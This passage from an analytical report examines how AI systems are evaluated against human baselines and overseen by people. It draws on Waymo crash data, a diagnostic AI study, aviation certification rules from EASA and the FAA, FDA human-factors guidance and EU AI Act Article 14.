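Once a fleet has driven far enough, evaluators can directly compare its crashes with those of human drivers. Waymo's own latest figures run to June 2026. Over about 271 million miles with no one at the wheel, in five US areas, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and 82% fewer in which an airbag opened, than average drivers would have had over the same distance there. Both figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

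Waymo also gives the first difference as 55 crashes, so people would have had about 58 serious crashes where Waymo's cars had about three. A count of three is small enough for luck to matter. If crashes happen independently, three crashes are consistent with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8. The true reduction could therefore be anywhere from 85% to 99%, and even 85% would be a large improvement on the average driver.

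A careful and competent driver would have fewer crashes than average, but nobody has measured how many fewer. Waymo's figure for airbag crashes is 82% below average, so careful and competent drivers would need to be more than 82% below average to do better than its cars on this measure. That seems unlikely, although it can't be ruled out without data on careful drivers alone.

These comparisons depend on three things besides the crash count.

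The first is exposure, or how far the cars drove. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that only operators who publish their mileage can be studied this way. For the whole US industry, researchers have to estimate the mileage. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimated about 300 million driverless miles by the end of 2025 by scaling up Waymo's 170 million. It averaged two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. The lower share alone would have given a total of about 350 million miles and the higher about 250 million, and the industry's crash rate would change accordingly. For companies that publish no mileage, researchers can still compare the mix of crash types with the mix among human drivers, although a fleet with the same mix could crash twice as often.

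Location matters too, because a mile in a dense city carries different risks from a mile of motorway. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of the first 7.1 million miles in which Waymo's researchers adjusted for the type of road and vehicle and for crashes that people never report. They found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to police than for human drivers. An earlier version of Waymo's page used human crash rates for surface streets only, which is fair as long as the cars stay off motorways.

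Human drivers' crashes are more likely to go unreported than those of driverless cars. Driverless-car companies have to report even minor crashes to the US government, whereas two people who scrape bumpers may just drive away. Suppose driverless cars and human drivers each have four minor crashes per million miles, but people report only half of theirs. Without a correction, the driverless cars would seem to crash twice as often. Serious crashes rarely go unreported, so they need little correction, but there are few of them to compare. Evaluators should therefore look at both kinds.

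*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows what can go wrong without these adjustments. It calculated 1.67 incidents per million driverless miles, which looks only slightly better than the 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for US drivers. But it counted near misses and software faults that no one would report to the police, and it divided incidents from several places by miles driven in California alone. Both problems make the driverless cars look worse than they were, and the paper warns against relying on the comparison.

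Insurance claims provide a check that depends less on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims over 25.3 million miles with two groups of human-driven cars:

| Compared with | Fewer property-damage claims | Fewer injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human-driven cars | 88% | 92% |
| Newest human-driven cars, with modern driver assistance | 86% | 90% |

The second row is close to the human-with-tools standard. By these figures, drivers of the newest cars had roughly 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, which may reflect who buys new cars as well as the technology. Waymo's lead is so large that the choice of standard hardly affects the result, but that choice would decide whether a system only 15% better than average passed.

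Waymo produced or helped to produce nearly all of this evidence. Its researchers publish their methods, and insurers have their own reasons to count claims accurately, so the basic finding is probably sound. But it applies only to one company's cars in the places where they operate. Another company's cars might do much worse, and the UK government has the same reservation about applying the figures to Britain.

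A regulator could not have had this evidence at the start either. Waymo's figures imply that people have one serious crash about every 4.7 million miles in these areas. By the rule of three used for supervisors, a new fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it was no worse than people. Regulators have to let vehicles onto the road before they can have such evidence, so they also need tests of behaviour.

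### An AI against physicians

Medicine has a similar problem in choosing which person to compare a system with. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic AI system, MAI-DxO. The study compared how often the system and generalist physicians were right when they worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests (Microsoft AI, *Building Medical Superintelligence*, October 2026).

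| Cases | AI correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians could use reference materials on the hard cases, but 36% is not the standard of care that such patients normally receive. A generalist baffled by a rare disease would usually consult colleagues or refer the patient to a specialist. If a team of the right specialists diagnosed 90% of the same cases, the AI would be far better than a generalist but still worse than the specialists at a large hospital. For a patient with no access to specialists, the generalist is the right comparison, and the AI's lead would matter a great deal.

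The emergency cases are a better guide to ordinary work. The AI's lead over physicians was 33 percentage points on these cases, down from 47 on the very hard ones but still large. The AI did slightly worse on the typical cases than on the very hard ones, so the and features that make a case hard for a physician don't seem to make it hard for the AI. This may be because the hard cases involve rare diseases, which a model can learn about from text but a physician may never have seen. Published cases could also have been in the model's training data, which would inflate its score on them.

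Asking questions and ordering tests is much closer to real diagnosis than answering an exam question. But a simulated patient doesn't get worse while waiting for a result, and the physician can't see that the patient looks grey. Physicians also do more than reach a final diagnosis. In an emergency department, it may be enough to rule out the conditions that could kill the patient that night, but a study that scored only the final diagnosis would give a physician no credit for doing so correctly.

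The results are evidence that the AI is better than generalists at diagnosing cases presented in this form, and they justify a trial with real patients. The trial should include physicians who use the AI, because a hospital deciding how to use it would want to know whether those physicians do better than the AI alone. In the earlier experiments on AI advice, people who received the advice often did worse than the AI alone.

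### Could a machine take a driving test?

If the standard is a competent person, machines could be tested as people are, and regulators have begun to do something like this. The UK's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use for automated vehicles, starting with commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering an assessment against a driver good enough to enter training as an examiner. Kusnirakova and Buhnova mention a more unusual proposal from 2021 to base certification on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person.

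Passing for a human driver seems the wrong goal. A car that copied human habits, including bad ones, could do well on such a test, while a safer car might fail by reacting faster than a person would. An examiner's framework is more useful because the examiner judges whether the driving was good.

In *Challenges for trustworthy autonomous vehicles*, Hoppe, Hagemann and colleagues ask why people accept that someone in Germany can get a driving licence after as little as nine hours of lessons. They wonder whether people are really trusting human intelligence. The statistics of a driving test suggest that they are. Suppose a learner handles 50 situations without a serious mistake. That alone shows only that the learner's failure rate is probably below 6% per situation, and a 6% failure rate would be terrible driving. Examiners are satisfied because they already know a great deal about people.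 A learner who stops for one pedestrian will recognise another who is wearing a costume or pushing a bicycle. The learner also wants to stay alive and knows that a child may follow a ball into the road.

Testers can't safely assume that a machine's behaviour in a sample of situations represents its behaviour in others. Uber's test car in Arizona had driven the same streets many times, yet it never correctly identified a woman pushing a bicycle. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) states that testers don't have to list every behaviour in advance, but they need to know enough about the range of possible behaviour for a sample to represent the whole. Ordinary experience gives testers this knowledge about people, but the developer of a learned system has to supply it, for instance by showing which changes in weather,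 lighting or clothing alter what a car detects.

Some assumptions are safer for machines than for people. A self-driving car doesn't get drunk or bored, and it won't drive carefully during a test and recklessly afterwards unless something in its software or surroundings changes. Cars with the same software and hardware should also behave in much the same way, so one long test can count for a whole fleet. Developers can also test the software in millions of simulated situations, far more than a learner driver could attempt. But any flaw the test misses will be in every car.

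Updates weaken the comparison further. A person who learns to drive a van doesn't normally forget how to stop at a red light, but retraining a network to improve one skill can damage another. Richard and colleagues argue that military AI agents that keep memories and choose their own tools may differ from one week to the next even if nobody has declared a change. Most cars change less than that, but a licence would still have to apply to a particular version of the software and the conditions in which it was tested.

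A driving test for machines is still worth having because it is cheap and the public understands it. An examiner may also spot rude or confusing driving that would not show up in a collision count. A car that fails should not be on the road, but a pass is much weaker evidence of safe driving than it would be for a person. It therefore makes sense that the UK plans to combine its behavioural assessment with technical approval and monitoring of vehicles in service.

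## How does aviation certification use evidence about pilots and controllers?

Unlike driverless cars, airliners still carry trained crews, so aviation authorities also assess whether people can work safely with the equipment. They had a rule about this for cockpits long before they had to consider learned systems, and they are now building on it.

### The existing cockpit rule

EASA's standards for large aeroplanes have included a rule on cockpit human factors, CS 25.1302, since 2007. The FAA adopted a US rule with the same number in 2013. Both treat many pilot errors as partly the designer's responsibility, because people make more mistakes with confusing equipment.

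EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper published in March 2024, explains that paragraphs (a) to (c) of CS 25.1302 aim to prevent errors by making equipment easy to use, while paragraph (d) deals with errors that happen anyway. Under the first three paragraphs, pilots must have the controls and information they need in a clear form, and the equipment must behave predictably and let them intervene. Under paragraph (d), the equipment must, as far as practicable, let the crew manage the errors that can reasonably be expected in service.

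Predictability is probably the hardest of these requirements for a learned system to meet. A pilot can memorise the conditions in which a conventional autopilot disconnects, but there may be no simple rule for when a neural network will misread a runway.

Paragraph (d) does not cover errors of manual flying skill, and it assumes that the crew acts in good faith. A manufacturer therefore does not have to show that its cockpit would be safe if a pilot streamed television on a phone, as Uber's operator did.

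Manufacturers show compliance partly by watching pilots use the equipment. Suppose a company develops a screen that recommends another airport when bad weather closes the destination. Its specialists list the errors they expect, such as entering the wrong fuel figure or accepting an airport whose runway is too short. Pilots then fly simulated diversions in which those errors are likely. If several pilots enter the wrong figure and none notices, the company changes the screen and repeats the trial. The trial produces a judgement about the design rather than an error rate. EASA's guidance on the rule treats the probability of crew error as impossible to predict.

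GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation*, a paper from an association of aircraft manufacturers, notes that tests for certification credit come towards the end of a programme. By then a redesign is expensive, so earlier trials probably do more to prevent errors.

GAMA also found that industry guidance lacks detailed criteria for choosing a representative set of pilots. A company could, for example, use its own test pilots or pilots from the authority. Test pilots look for faults as part of their job, so they may catch an error that a tired airline pilot would miss.

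Air traffic control equipment has no equivalent rule, so the same kind of assistant could be subject to a usability rule in a cockpit but not in a control tower. The EU regulation on air traffic services covers stress, fatigue and rostering, but does not require equipment designers to consider human factors. A safety assessment of any change must consider its effect on people, but that is narrower than assessing whether the equipment is easy to use. Instead of setting a usability rule, EASA refers applicants to existing methods, such as one from the European air traffic research programme SESAR.

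### EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies learned systems by what they do and how much authority the person keeps. Authority here means being able to decide without the other party's approval.

| Level | What the system does | Person's authority | Example from EASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full | Better display of nearby traffic |
| 1B | Helps the person choose between options | Full | Suggesting the best diversion |
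| 2A | Acts automatically, but the person can check every decision | Full | Configuring the aircraft for its approach |
| 2B | Makes and carries out some decisions fairly independently, under supervision | Partial | Virtual co-pilot for a single pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but the person can override it when alerted | Limited | One person on the ground managing several drones |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | None | Fully autonomous flight |

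In a September 2026 summary, EASA added a Level 0 for systems that process information with no direct user or link to a decision.

A system keeps the same level throughout a flight, and the level reflects the most it can do. A virtual co-pilot that spends most of its time reading checklists is still at Level 2B if it can also make and carry out decisions fairly independently. An applicant who is unsure between two levels should assume the higher one.

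The evidence needed about people depends on the level. At Level 1B, a pilot receives advice and acts on it, so an evaluator can measure appropriate reliance by comparing decisions before and after the advice. At Level 2, the system can act and the pilot has to notice and stop a bad action, so staged failures become more useful. At Level 3A, the person intervenes after an alert. A trial in which everyone responds well to alerts would provide no evidence about failures that the system doesn't detect.

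The level does not show how dangerous a failure would be, since even a Level 1A display can be safety-critical if pilots depend on it. For now, EASA will not accept learned components at the two highest assurance levels for aircraft, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

### What applicants should design, and what they should show

The 2024 concept paper lists objectives for applicants, most with an anticipated means of compliance, which is a method EASA expects to accept as showing that an applicant has met the objective. One general objective applies throughout: the applicant should involve representatives of the end users from planning through to approval, and document how. The human-factors objectives are more specific about design than about evidence:

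| Subject | What the applicant should design | Evidence with users |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Clear explanations that help the user judge whether a decision is appropriate | No specific trial |
| Shared situation awareness | A system whose picture of the situation reflects the user's, and which the user can change | Trials showing that the system's picture represents the user's |
| Cross-checks | A system that asks the user to confirm decisions where procedures require it | No specific trial, but a review of procedures |
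| Errors caused by design | An interface that makes errors less likely | Tests with as broad a range of users as possible |

EASA expects explanations from Level 1B upwards. If a system can lower the landing gear, the crew should know before it does so, because the gear affects the aircraft's performance. In an emergency, the explanation can come afterwards. The explanation might include the system's goal, its sources of data and the weight it gave to each factor.

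EASA also suggests adjusting how detailed an explanation is to the user's trust, since a pilot who trusts the system may accept a shorter one. This could backfire, because a pilot who trusts the system too much would then get the least information for spotting its mistakes. Experiments on explanations have had mixed results, so a trial would be useful. An evaluator could give pilots a mix of good and wrong recommendations, with and without explanations, and see whether the explanations help them reject the wrong ones without also rejecting good ones.

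The concept paper calls for user trials of shared situation awareness, but how closely the system's picture of the situation matches the pilot's is a doubtful measure of safety. Suppose an experimenter freezes a simulation and asks a pilot 40 questions about traffic, weather and fuel, and the pilot gets 34 right. A system that copied the pilot's picture would match on all 40 answers, including the six mistakes, while a system that was right about everything would match on only 34 but could warn the pilot about the other six.

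Another objective is for systems to detect a user's poor decisions in time-critical situations. A system that always shared the user's view could hardly do this. Trials should therefore compare the pilot's and the system's pictures of the situation with what is happening in the simulator, and record whether the two discover their disagreements in time.

The objective on cross-checks adapts an existing practice, the "two man rule", in which one crew member confirms certain actions by another. The system should give the user enough information and time to intervene. It should also choose a suitable channel, such as a visual message when the pilot is listening to the radio. A separate objective deals with incomplete or incorrect cross-checks. If a learned system replaces one of two people, the applicant should review the procedures to ensure they remain at least as effective as with two people.

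That is a meaningful standard, but the concept paper does not specify a trial for it, and a convincing trial would be large. Suppose two-pilot crews catch 90% of planted errors, and a single pilot with the system does equally well. A company would need about 110 crews of each kind, each facing one error, to have an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that the single-pilot arrangement is no more than 10 percentage points worse. For a margin of 5 points, it would need about 450 of each kind. As with repeated tests of the same drivers, planting several errors per crew would reduce the number of crews needed by less than it seems.

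A cross-check can also become a habit. EASA expects slips, or unintended actions, to matter more as people have to acknowledge and approve more of what a system does. A trial in which a pilot confirms three interesting decisions would not show what happens when the same pilot confirms 30 routine ones.

### EASA's objective on over-reliance

In an ethics objective in the same paper, EASA asks applicants to ensure that a system "bears no risk of creating overreliance". It calls systems that could create over-reliance unacceptable in aviation. EASA distinguishes reliance from over-reliance by whether the user is able to oversee the system, and it asks for tests to verify that users can do so.

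If this objective is taken literally, no useful system could meet it. According to the paper's own discussion of human error, as AI becomes more reliable, users will rely on it without fully understanding its limitations and will be more likely to make errors when it fails.

EASA's definition of over-reliance also differs from the one in most experiments, where it means following wrong advice. A pilot may be capable of overseeing a system and still accept a wrong recommendation because the last 200 were right. The same trial could therefore show no over-reliance under EASA's definition but a lot under the experimental one. An applicant could cover both meanings by testing whether pilots can intervene when told to, and separately whether they do so when nobody has warned them of an error.

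### Which documents are binding

The concept paper is guidance, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed at this stage. According to its 2023 roadmap, however, EASA already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that the normal standards don't fully cover.

| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
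| US rule § 25.1302 | 2013 | Binding regulation |
| CS 25.1302 | 2007 | EASA standard that becomes part of an aeroplane's certification requirements |
| Guidance on both rules | Various | Accepted ways to comply |
| AI concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Guidance |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Proposal |
| AI concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Draft guidance |

NPA 2025-07 is a notice of proposed amendment, which EASA uses to invite comment on planned rules. EASA drafted it in response to the EU AI Act, to create a general framework for trustworthy AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reported that the notice covers Levels 1 and 2 and that the consultation would last three months.

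The third concept paper extends the guidance to Level 3, where the person may be remote or absent. It also covers more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA (2026) asked for comments by 12 August.

A general framework still has to fit into the separate rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other fields. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal would do this in 2026. It had probably not appeared by early September, because EASA's summary for a conference that month lists the first proposal and the third concept paper but not the second proposal. Until the new rules are in force, a manufacturer that wants to put a learned assistant in a cockpit has to satisfy CS 25.1302 and any conditions EASA attaches to the project.

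The FAA's advisory circular *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) gives methods of complying with its cockpit rule, § 25.1302. Much as in Europe, it aims to minimise design-related errors and help crews detect and manage those that occur. But it predates the current interest in learned systems, so an applicant and the FAA may have to work out in each project what "predictable" means for a neural network.

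EASA's objectives for learned systems give applicants early notice of what to expect. They also commit applicants to design ideas that have had little use in service, and EASA acknowledges that current technology may not be able to meet some of the objectives.

### HAIKU's trials with pilots and controllers

HAIKU, an EU research project, has developed guidance for designers of AI systems that work with people in aviation. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, presents 165 requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness. Some cover staff competence and well-being, which are outside a regulator's usual concerns but can affect whether people notice an AI's errors.

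Cockpit rules grew out of decades of accidents and experience, and a series of accidents involving automation followed the switch from dials to electronic displays. The paper supports writing requirements before AI systems are in service because AI may develop too fast for the industry to learn that way again. It suggests that the critical step is from Level 2A to 2B, because today's civil cockpits have nothing like a system that takes the initiative and negotiates with the crew.

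The project applied the requirements to three prototypes:

- A cockpit assistant helps a single pilot recover from a sudden shock, which can disrupt thinking for about 20 seconds. It directs the pilot to the instruments that matter.
- A second cockpit assistant helps a crew choose another airport, taking account of fuel, runway length and passengers' connections.
- A tower assistant carries out repetitive tasks for a controller who handles an airport remotely. It can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them.

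Licensed pilots and controllers worked with the prototypes in human-in-the-loop simulations. The paper concludes that the requirements suit designs at different stages and with different degrees of autonomy, and that design teams find them acceptable. That acceptance is encouraging, because the 165 requirements help only if designers use them, but it is not evidence that a pilot would reject a bad diversion.

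The tower assistant shows why that needs a separate test. When a system acts unless someone vetoes it, silence can mean that the controller agrees or isn't looking. Both produce the same record, and the same result as long as the assistant is right. An evaluator could tell them apart by staging an error, such as a landing clearance while another aircraft is still on the runway, and recording where the controller was looking and how soon they vetoed the clearance.

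### Should there be a pass mark for reliance?

Neither CS 25.1302 nor the human-factors objectives in the 2024 concept paper set a numerical pass mark for trust or reliance. The rules now in preparation could include one, but they will probably take the same qualitative approach, because EASA plans to base them on that paper.

A pass mark for trust would be a mistake, since trust scores depend on how the questions are worded and a high score may be dangerous. A pass mark for reliance is more defensible because it would be based on what pilots do. Without a pass mark for reliance, an applicant can run a trial, find that pilots accepted a quarter of the wrong recommendations, and argue that this is acceptable. Two authorities could also reach opposite conclusions about the same result.

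Aircraft certification already uses numerical limits for equipment failures, and these could suggest how many AI errors a crew would have to catch. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 flight hours, and the only protection is a pilot who notices it:

| Result of an uncaught error | Usual limit | Highest acceptable miss rate | Trials with no misses needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
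| Major | 1 in 100,000 hours | 10% | 29 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million hours | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion hours | 0.001% | About 300,000 |

The miss rate is the limit divided by the system's error rate, and the last column assumes independent trials and 95% confidence. On these figures, a pass mark would be practical for major failures but unrealistic for the others. EASA currently excludes learned components from the hazardous and catastrophic categories, so the systems it will accept are roughly those for which a simulator trial could verify a pass mark.

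EASA's view that nobody can predict the probability of crew error is a serious objection to this calculation, since a miss rate measured in a simulator may not hold after pilots have had a year of faultless advice. But a pass mark could serve as a minimum requirement. If pilots miss 30% of planted errors when they are rested and know that someone is watching, they are unlikely to do better at the end of a night flight.

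Manufacturers could also meet a badly designed pass mark without making anything safer. If the rule only limited how often pilots accept wrong advice, a company could pass by making them suspicious of all advice, so the rule would also need a minimum for accepting good advice. A company could also test pilots on obvious errors, or choose its most alert pilots for the test. A pass rate of 90% means little unless the authority knows how hard the errors were to spot and who took the test. GAMA's paper shows that there is still little guidance on choosing the pilots.

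Given these problems, a single number for all of aviation would be a poor idea. A tower assistant that suggests the order of landings and a cockpit assistant that responds to an emergency need different scenarios and allow people different amounts of time. It would make more sense for each applicant to agree the scenarios, the selection of pilots or controllers and the pass marks with the authority before the trial. EASA already expects applicants to set target values and thresholds for monitoring a system in service, so setting them for reliance before approval would be a modest extension.

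## What evidence about users do medical, EU and military approvals ask for?

Aviation authorities leave most details of a user trial to the applicant. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, gives more specific advice on who should take part in trials and what should happen if participants make dangerous mistakes. EU law on AI requires systems that people can oversee, and the US military tests equipment with the troops who will use it.

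### From a possible error to a final test

The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) describes a process for manufacturers that starts with a list of possible mistakes and ends with a test with users. A use error is something a user does, or fails to do, that differs from what the manufacturer expected and could cause harm, unless a device failure was the only cause. A critical task is one in which a use error could seriously harm someone, including by compromising their care.

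A company seeking FDA approval for an AI tool that suggests insulin doses to nurses would first describe the nurses, their wards and every part of the interface, including labels and training. It would then use problems with similar products, expert reviews, interviews and early trials to identify possible use errors, such as a nurse accepting a dose based on another patient's weight. The FDA ranks these errors by how much harm they could do and largely ignores how likely they are, because their probability is very hard to determine. EASA takes the same view of pilots' errors.

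Next, the company tries to remove the hazard. The best remedy is a design that prevents the mistake, such as software that takes the weight from the right patient's record. A warning on the screen is second best. Instructions and training come last, because people forget them.

The final test uses the finished product. Participants represent the real users and perform every critical task in realistic conditions. They can consult the instructions if real users would have them, but are not told to. They get the same training as real users, then wait at least an hour or so before the test to allow for some forgetting. They don't think aloud, because people don't normally do that at work. The company's own employees can take part only in rare cases, such as when all the users are its service staff.

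Observers record errors and close calls, in which someone makes a mistake but recovers before it does harm, and then interview the participants. Both steps are necessary because some participants make several errors without noticing, while others make none but describe a screen that nearly misled them.

The international standard IEC 62366-1 takes a similar approach. It calls the early trials formative evaluation and the final test summative evaluation, and it sets no minimum number of participants. The FDA revised its guidance on 3 August 2026, partly to bring its definitions closer to the standard's. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), an article from a consultancy, reports that the agency's core expectations did not change. Research Collective, another consultancy, lists the three changes: new definitions, a shorter section on documentation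 and the removal of a model report. The advice on the final test therefore still applies.

### Why fifteen participants?

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Nurses and patients who use the same device count as two groups, so a test with both should include at least 30 people.

The number comes from a 2003 study by Faulkner, in which 60 people used the same software. Faulkner drew repeated samples from the 60 and counted how many of the known problems each sample found. Samples of five found 86% of the problems on average, but one sample found only 55%. Samples of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%. Doubling the sample to 30 added only about two percentage points.

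Those results apply to one program, and the FDA acknowledges that no formula gives the right number of participants for a particular device. If a problem affects each user independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of the 15 participants runs into it is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵.

| Share of users the problem affects | Chance that 15 participants reveal it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 96% |
| 10% | 79% |
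| 1% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% |

Fifteen people are therefore enough to find a confusing button, but not a mistake that one nurse in a thousand would make. As the calculation for supervisors showed, 15 successes also cannot prove that an error is rare.

The FDA wants the company to use the test to find out why each error happened. It doesn't use the test to estimate error rates, and it sets no numerical pass mark. In one of its hypothetical examples, three participants start flushing an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. In interviews, these three and two others who made no error say the options on the screen confused them. The company redesigns the screen and repeats the test, and nobody makes the error.

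This method works less well for an AI's mistakes. If a company expects nurses to check each dose, a nurse who accepts a wrong one has probably made a use error, because the software's failure was not the only cause. But if the software is wrong in 2% of cases and 15 nurses each handle 20 patients, they will see about six wrong doses in total, too few to measure how often nurses catch them. The company would have to plant wrong doses in the test or run a larger study.

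### A reader study for one approved device

For software that interprets medical images, the larger study is usually a reader study, in which clinicians read the same images with and without the software. OsteoDetect, made by Imagen Technologies, marks possible wrist fractures on X-rays. The FDA authorised it in May 2018. According to the agency's public summary, 24 clinicians read 200 cases both ways:

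| | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with OsteoDetect |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures correctly identified | 74.7% | 80.3% |
| Cases without a fracture correctly cleared | 88.9% | 91.4% |

Out of 100 fractures, the clinicians would miss about 25 without the software and 20 with it. In a separate test on 1,000 images, the software alone identified 92.1% of fractures and correctly cleared 90.2% of the images without one. The two tests used different images, so the comparison is rough, but the clinicians seem to have rejected or overlooked many correct markings. This fits the earlier experiments on AI advice.

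The FDA also created a regulation for this type of software, which requires the manufacturer to assess whether the software improves its intended users' performance, so testing the software alone is not enough. However, the requirement is about average performance. OsteoDetect could have produced a gain of 5.6 percentage points by correcting six errors per 100 fractures and causing almost none, or by correcting 16 and causing ten. Since each clinician read every case with and without OsteoDetect, the company could have counted the errors the software seemed to cause.

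### What the FDA gets to see

A company may run a user test without sending the results to the FDA. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, notes that the agency has asked for such information for years, but that companies could not always tell which devices needed a test. Since 1 August 2026, the FDA has sorted submissions into three categories, which two of its staff explained at a town hall, FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026):

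| Category | When it applies | What the company submits | FDA's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A change that doesn't affect users, uses, interface, training or labels | A conclusion and short summary | A better algorithm for detecting lesions in the gut |
| 2 | No critical tasks are new or affected, or there are good reasons not to submit a new test | A detailed rationale | A larger reservoir for an implanted drug pump |
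| 3 | Critical tasks are new or affected, and the existing evidence is not enough | A full report with the final user test | A touchscreen in place of the pump's old controls |

The categories determine what a company submits, but not how much testing it should do. They suit a drug pump well because most of what can confuse its user is on the screen or in the instructions.

The lesion detector is a harder case. Suppose the old algorithm raised so many false alarms that doctors looked closely at everything it marked. The new one is nearly always right, so after a few months they stop looking closely. The screen is the same, but doctors now rely on the software more, and a short statement that the update doesn't affect users would leave this out. The company would separately have to show that the new algorithm detects lesions.

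### Decision support that the FDA doesn't review

Some software for doctors never reaches the FDA, because Congress excluded it from the legal definition of a medical device in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. Software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
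2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA still counts software as a medical device if it advises patients or supports urgent decisions. A doctor with seconds to act can't review the software's reasoning, and the FDA expects automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion, to be stronger when time is short.

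Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's analysis of a version published three weeks earlier, calls the changes from the 2022 guidance incremental. One concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list. The FDA still considers this a device, but does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Small differences can decide the matter:

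| FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | FDA still reviews it as a device |
|---|---|
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Does the same, but also analyses spectroscopy data |
| Predicts the risk of a future heart attack or stroke | Predicts that risk for the next 24 hours |
| Drafts a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Analyses the image itself |

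The fourth criterion is the weakest part of this scheme. It depends on what the developer intends the software to make possible, and the FDA suggests meeting it with plain-language information about the data, the method and the patient. Experiments on explanations give little reason to expect this information to help doctors reject wrong advice. The FDA says developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to check whether they meet the criterion, but a developer that believes its product is exempt won't submit the results to anyone.

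A language model like the one in the Kenyan clinics might qualify for the exclusion in the United States if it explained its advice well enough. Nobody would then be required to check, as the Kenyan panel did, how well clinicians judge that advice.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest requirements to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and medical devices. Under Article 14, a provider has to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to:

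- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware that they may tend to over-rely on it
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt. Organisations that use high-risk systems, including employers, must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

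Article 14 requires only that people can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on a system, whereas EASA asks for systems that carry no risk of over-reliance. A provider might try to satisfy Article 14 with a paragraph in the manual, but a recruiter could read that paragraph, agree with it and still accept every ranking the software produces.

### Who checks, and from when?

For most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the provider checks its own compliance and signs a declaration. For biometric systems, the provider can do this only if it has followed harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the EU accepts as evidence of compliance. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products.

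AI inside a regulated product goes through that product's own approval procedure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, clarifies that containing high-risk AI does not by itself mean a product needs a notified body. Manufacturers can still rely on harmonised standards instead if the product's own law allows it. Software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients will generally still need a notified body, because EU medical-device law requires one.

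The amendment also postponed the requirements. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, six days before the rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

| High-risk system | Who checks compliance | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric | Provider if it follows harmonised standards, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
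| Other stand-alone, such as hiring or education | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a product such as a medical device | Whoever the product's own law specifies | 2 August 2028 |

The Act is therefore in force, but no provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. The Act mostly does not apply directly to cars and aircraft. Their own rules will eventually include matching requirements, which is why EASA is drafting some.

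Late standards were one reason for the delay. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies were meant to have the standards before the requirements applied, and that work on them continues. One draft, prEN 18229-1, covers human oversight. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers, so if the final version requires only a stop button and a warning, few companies will do more.

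There may also be a shortage of bodies authorised to do the assessments. Under the amendment, notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can also assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for products apply. The bodies can apply for full designation under the Act at any time, but if many apply late, manufacturers could have to wait.

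### Can anyone test for effective oversight?

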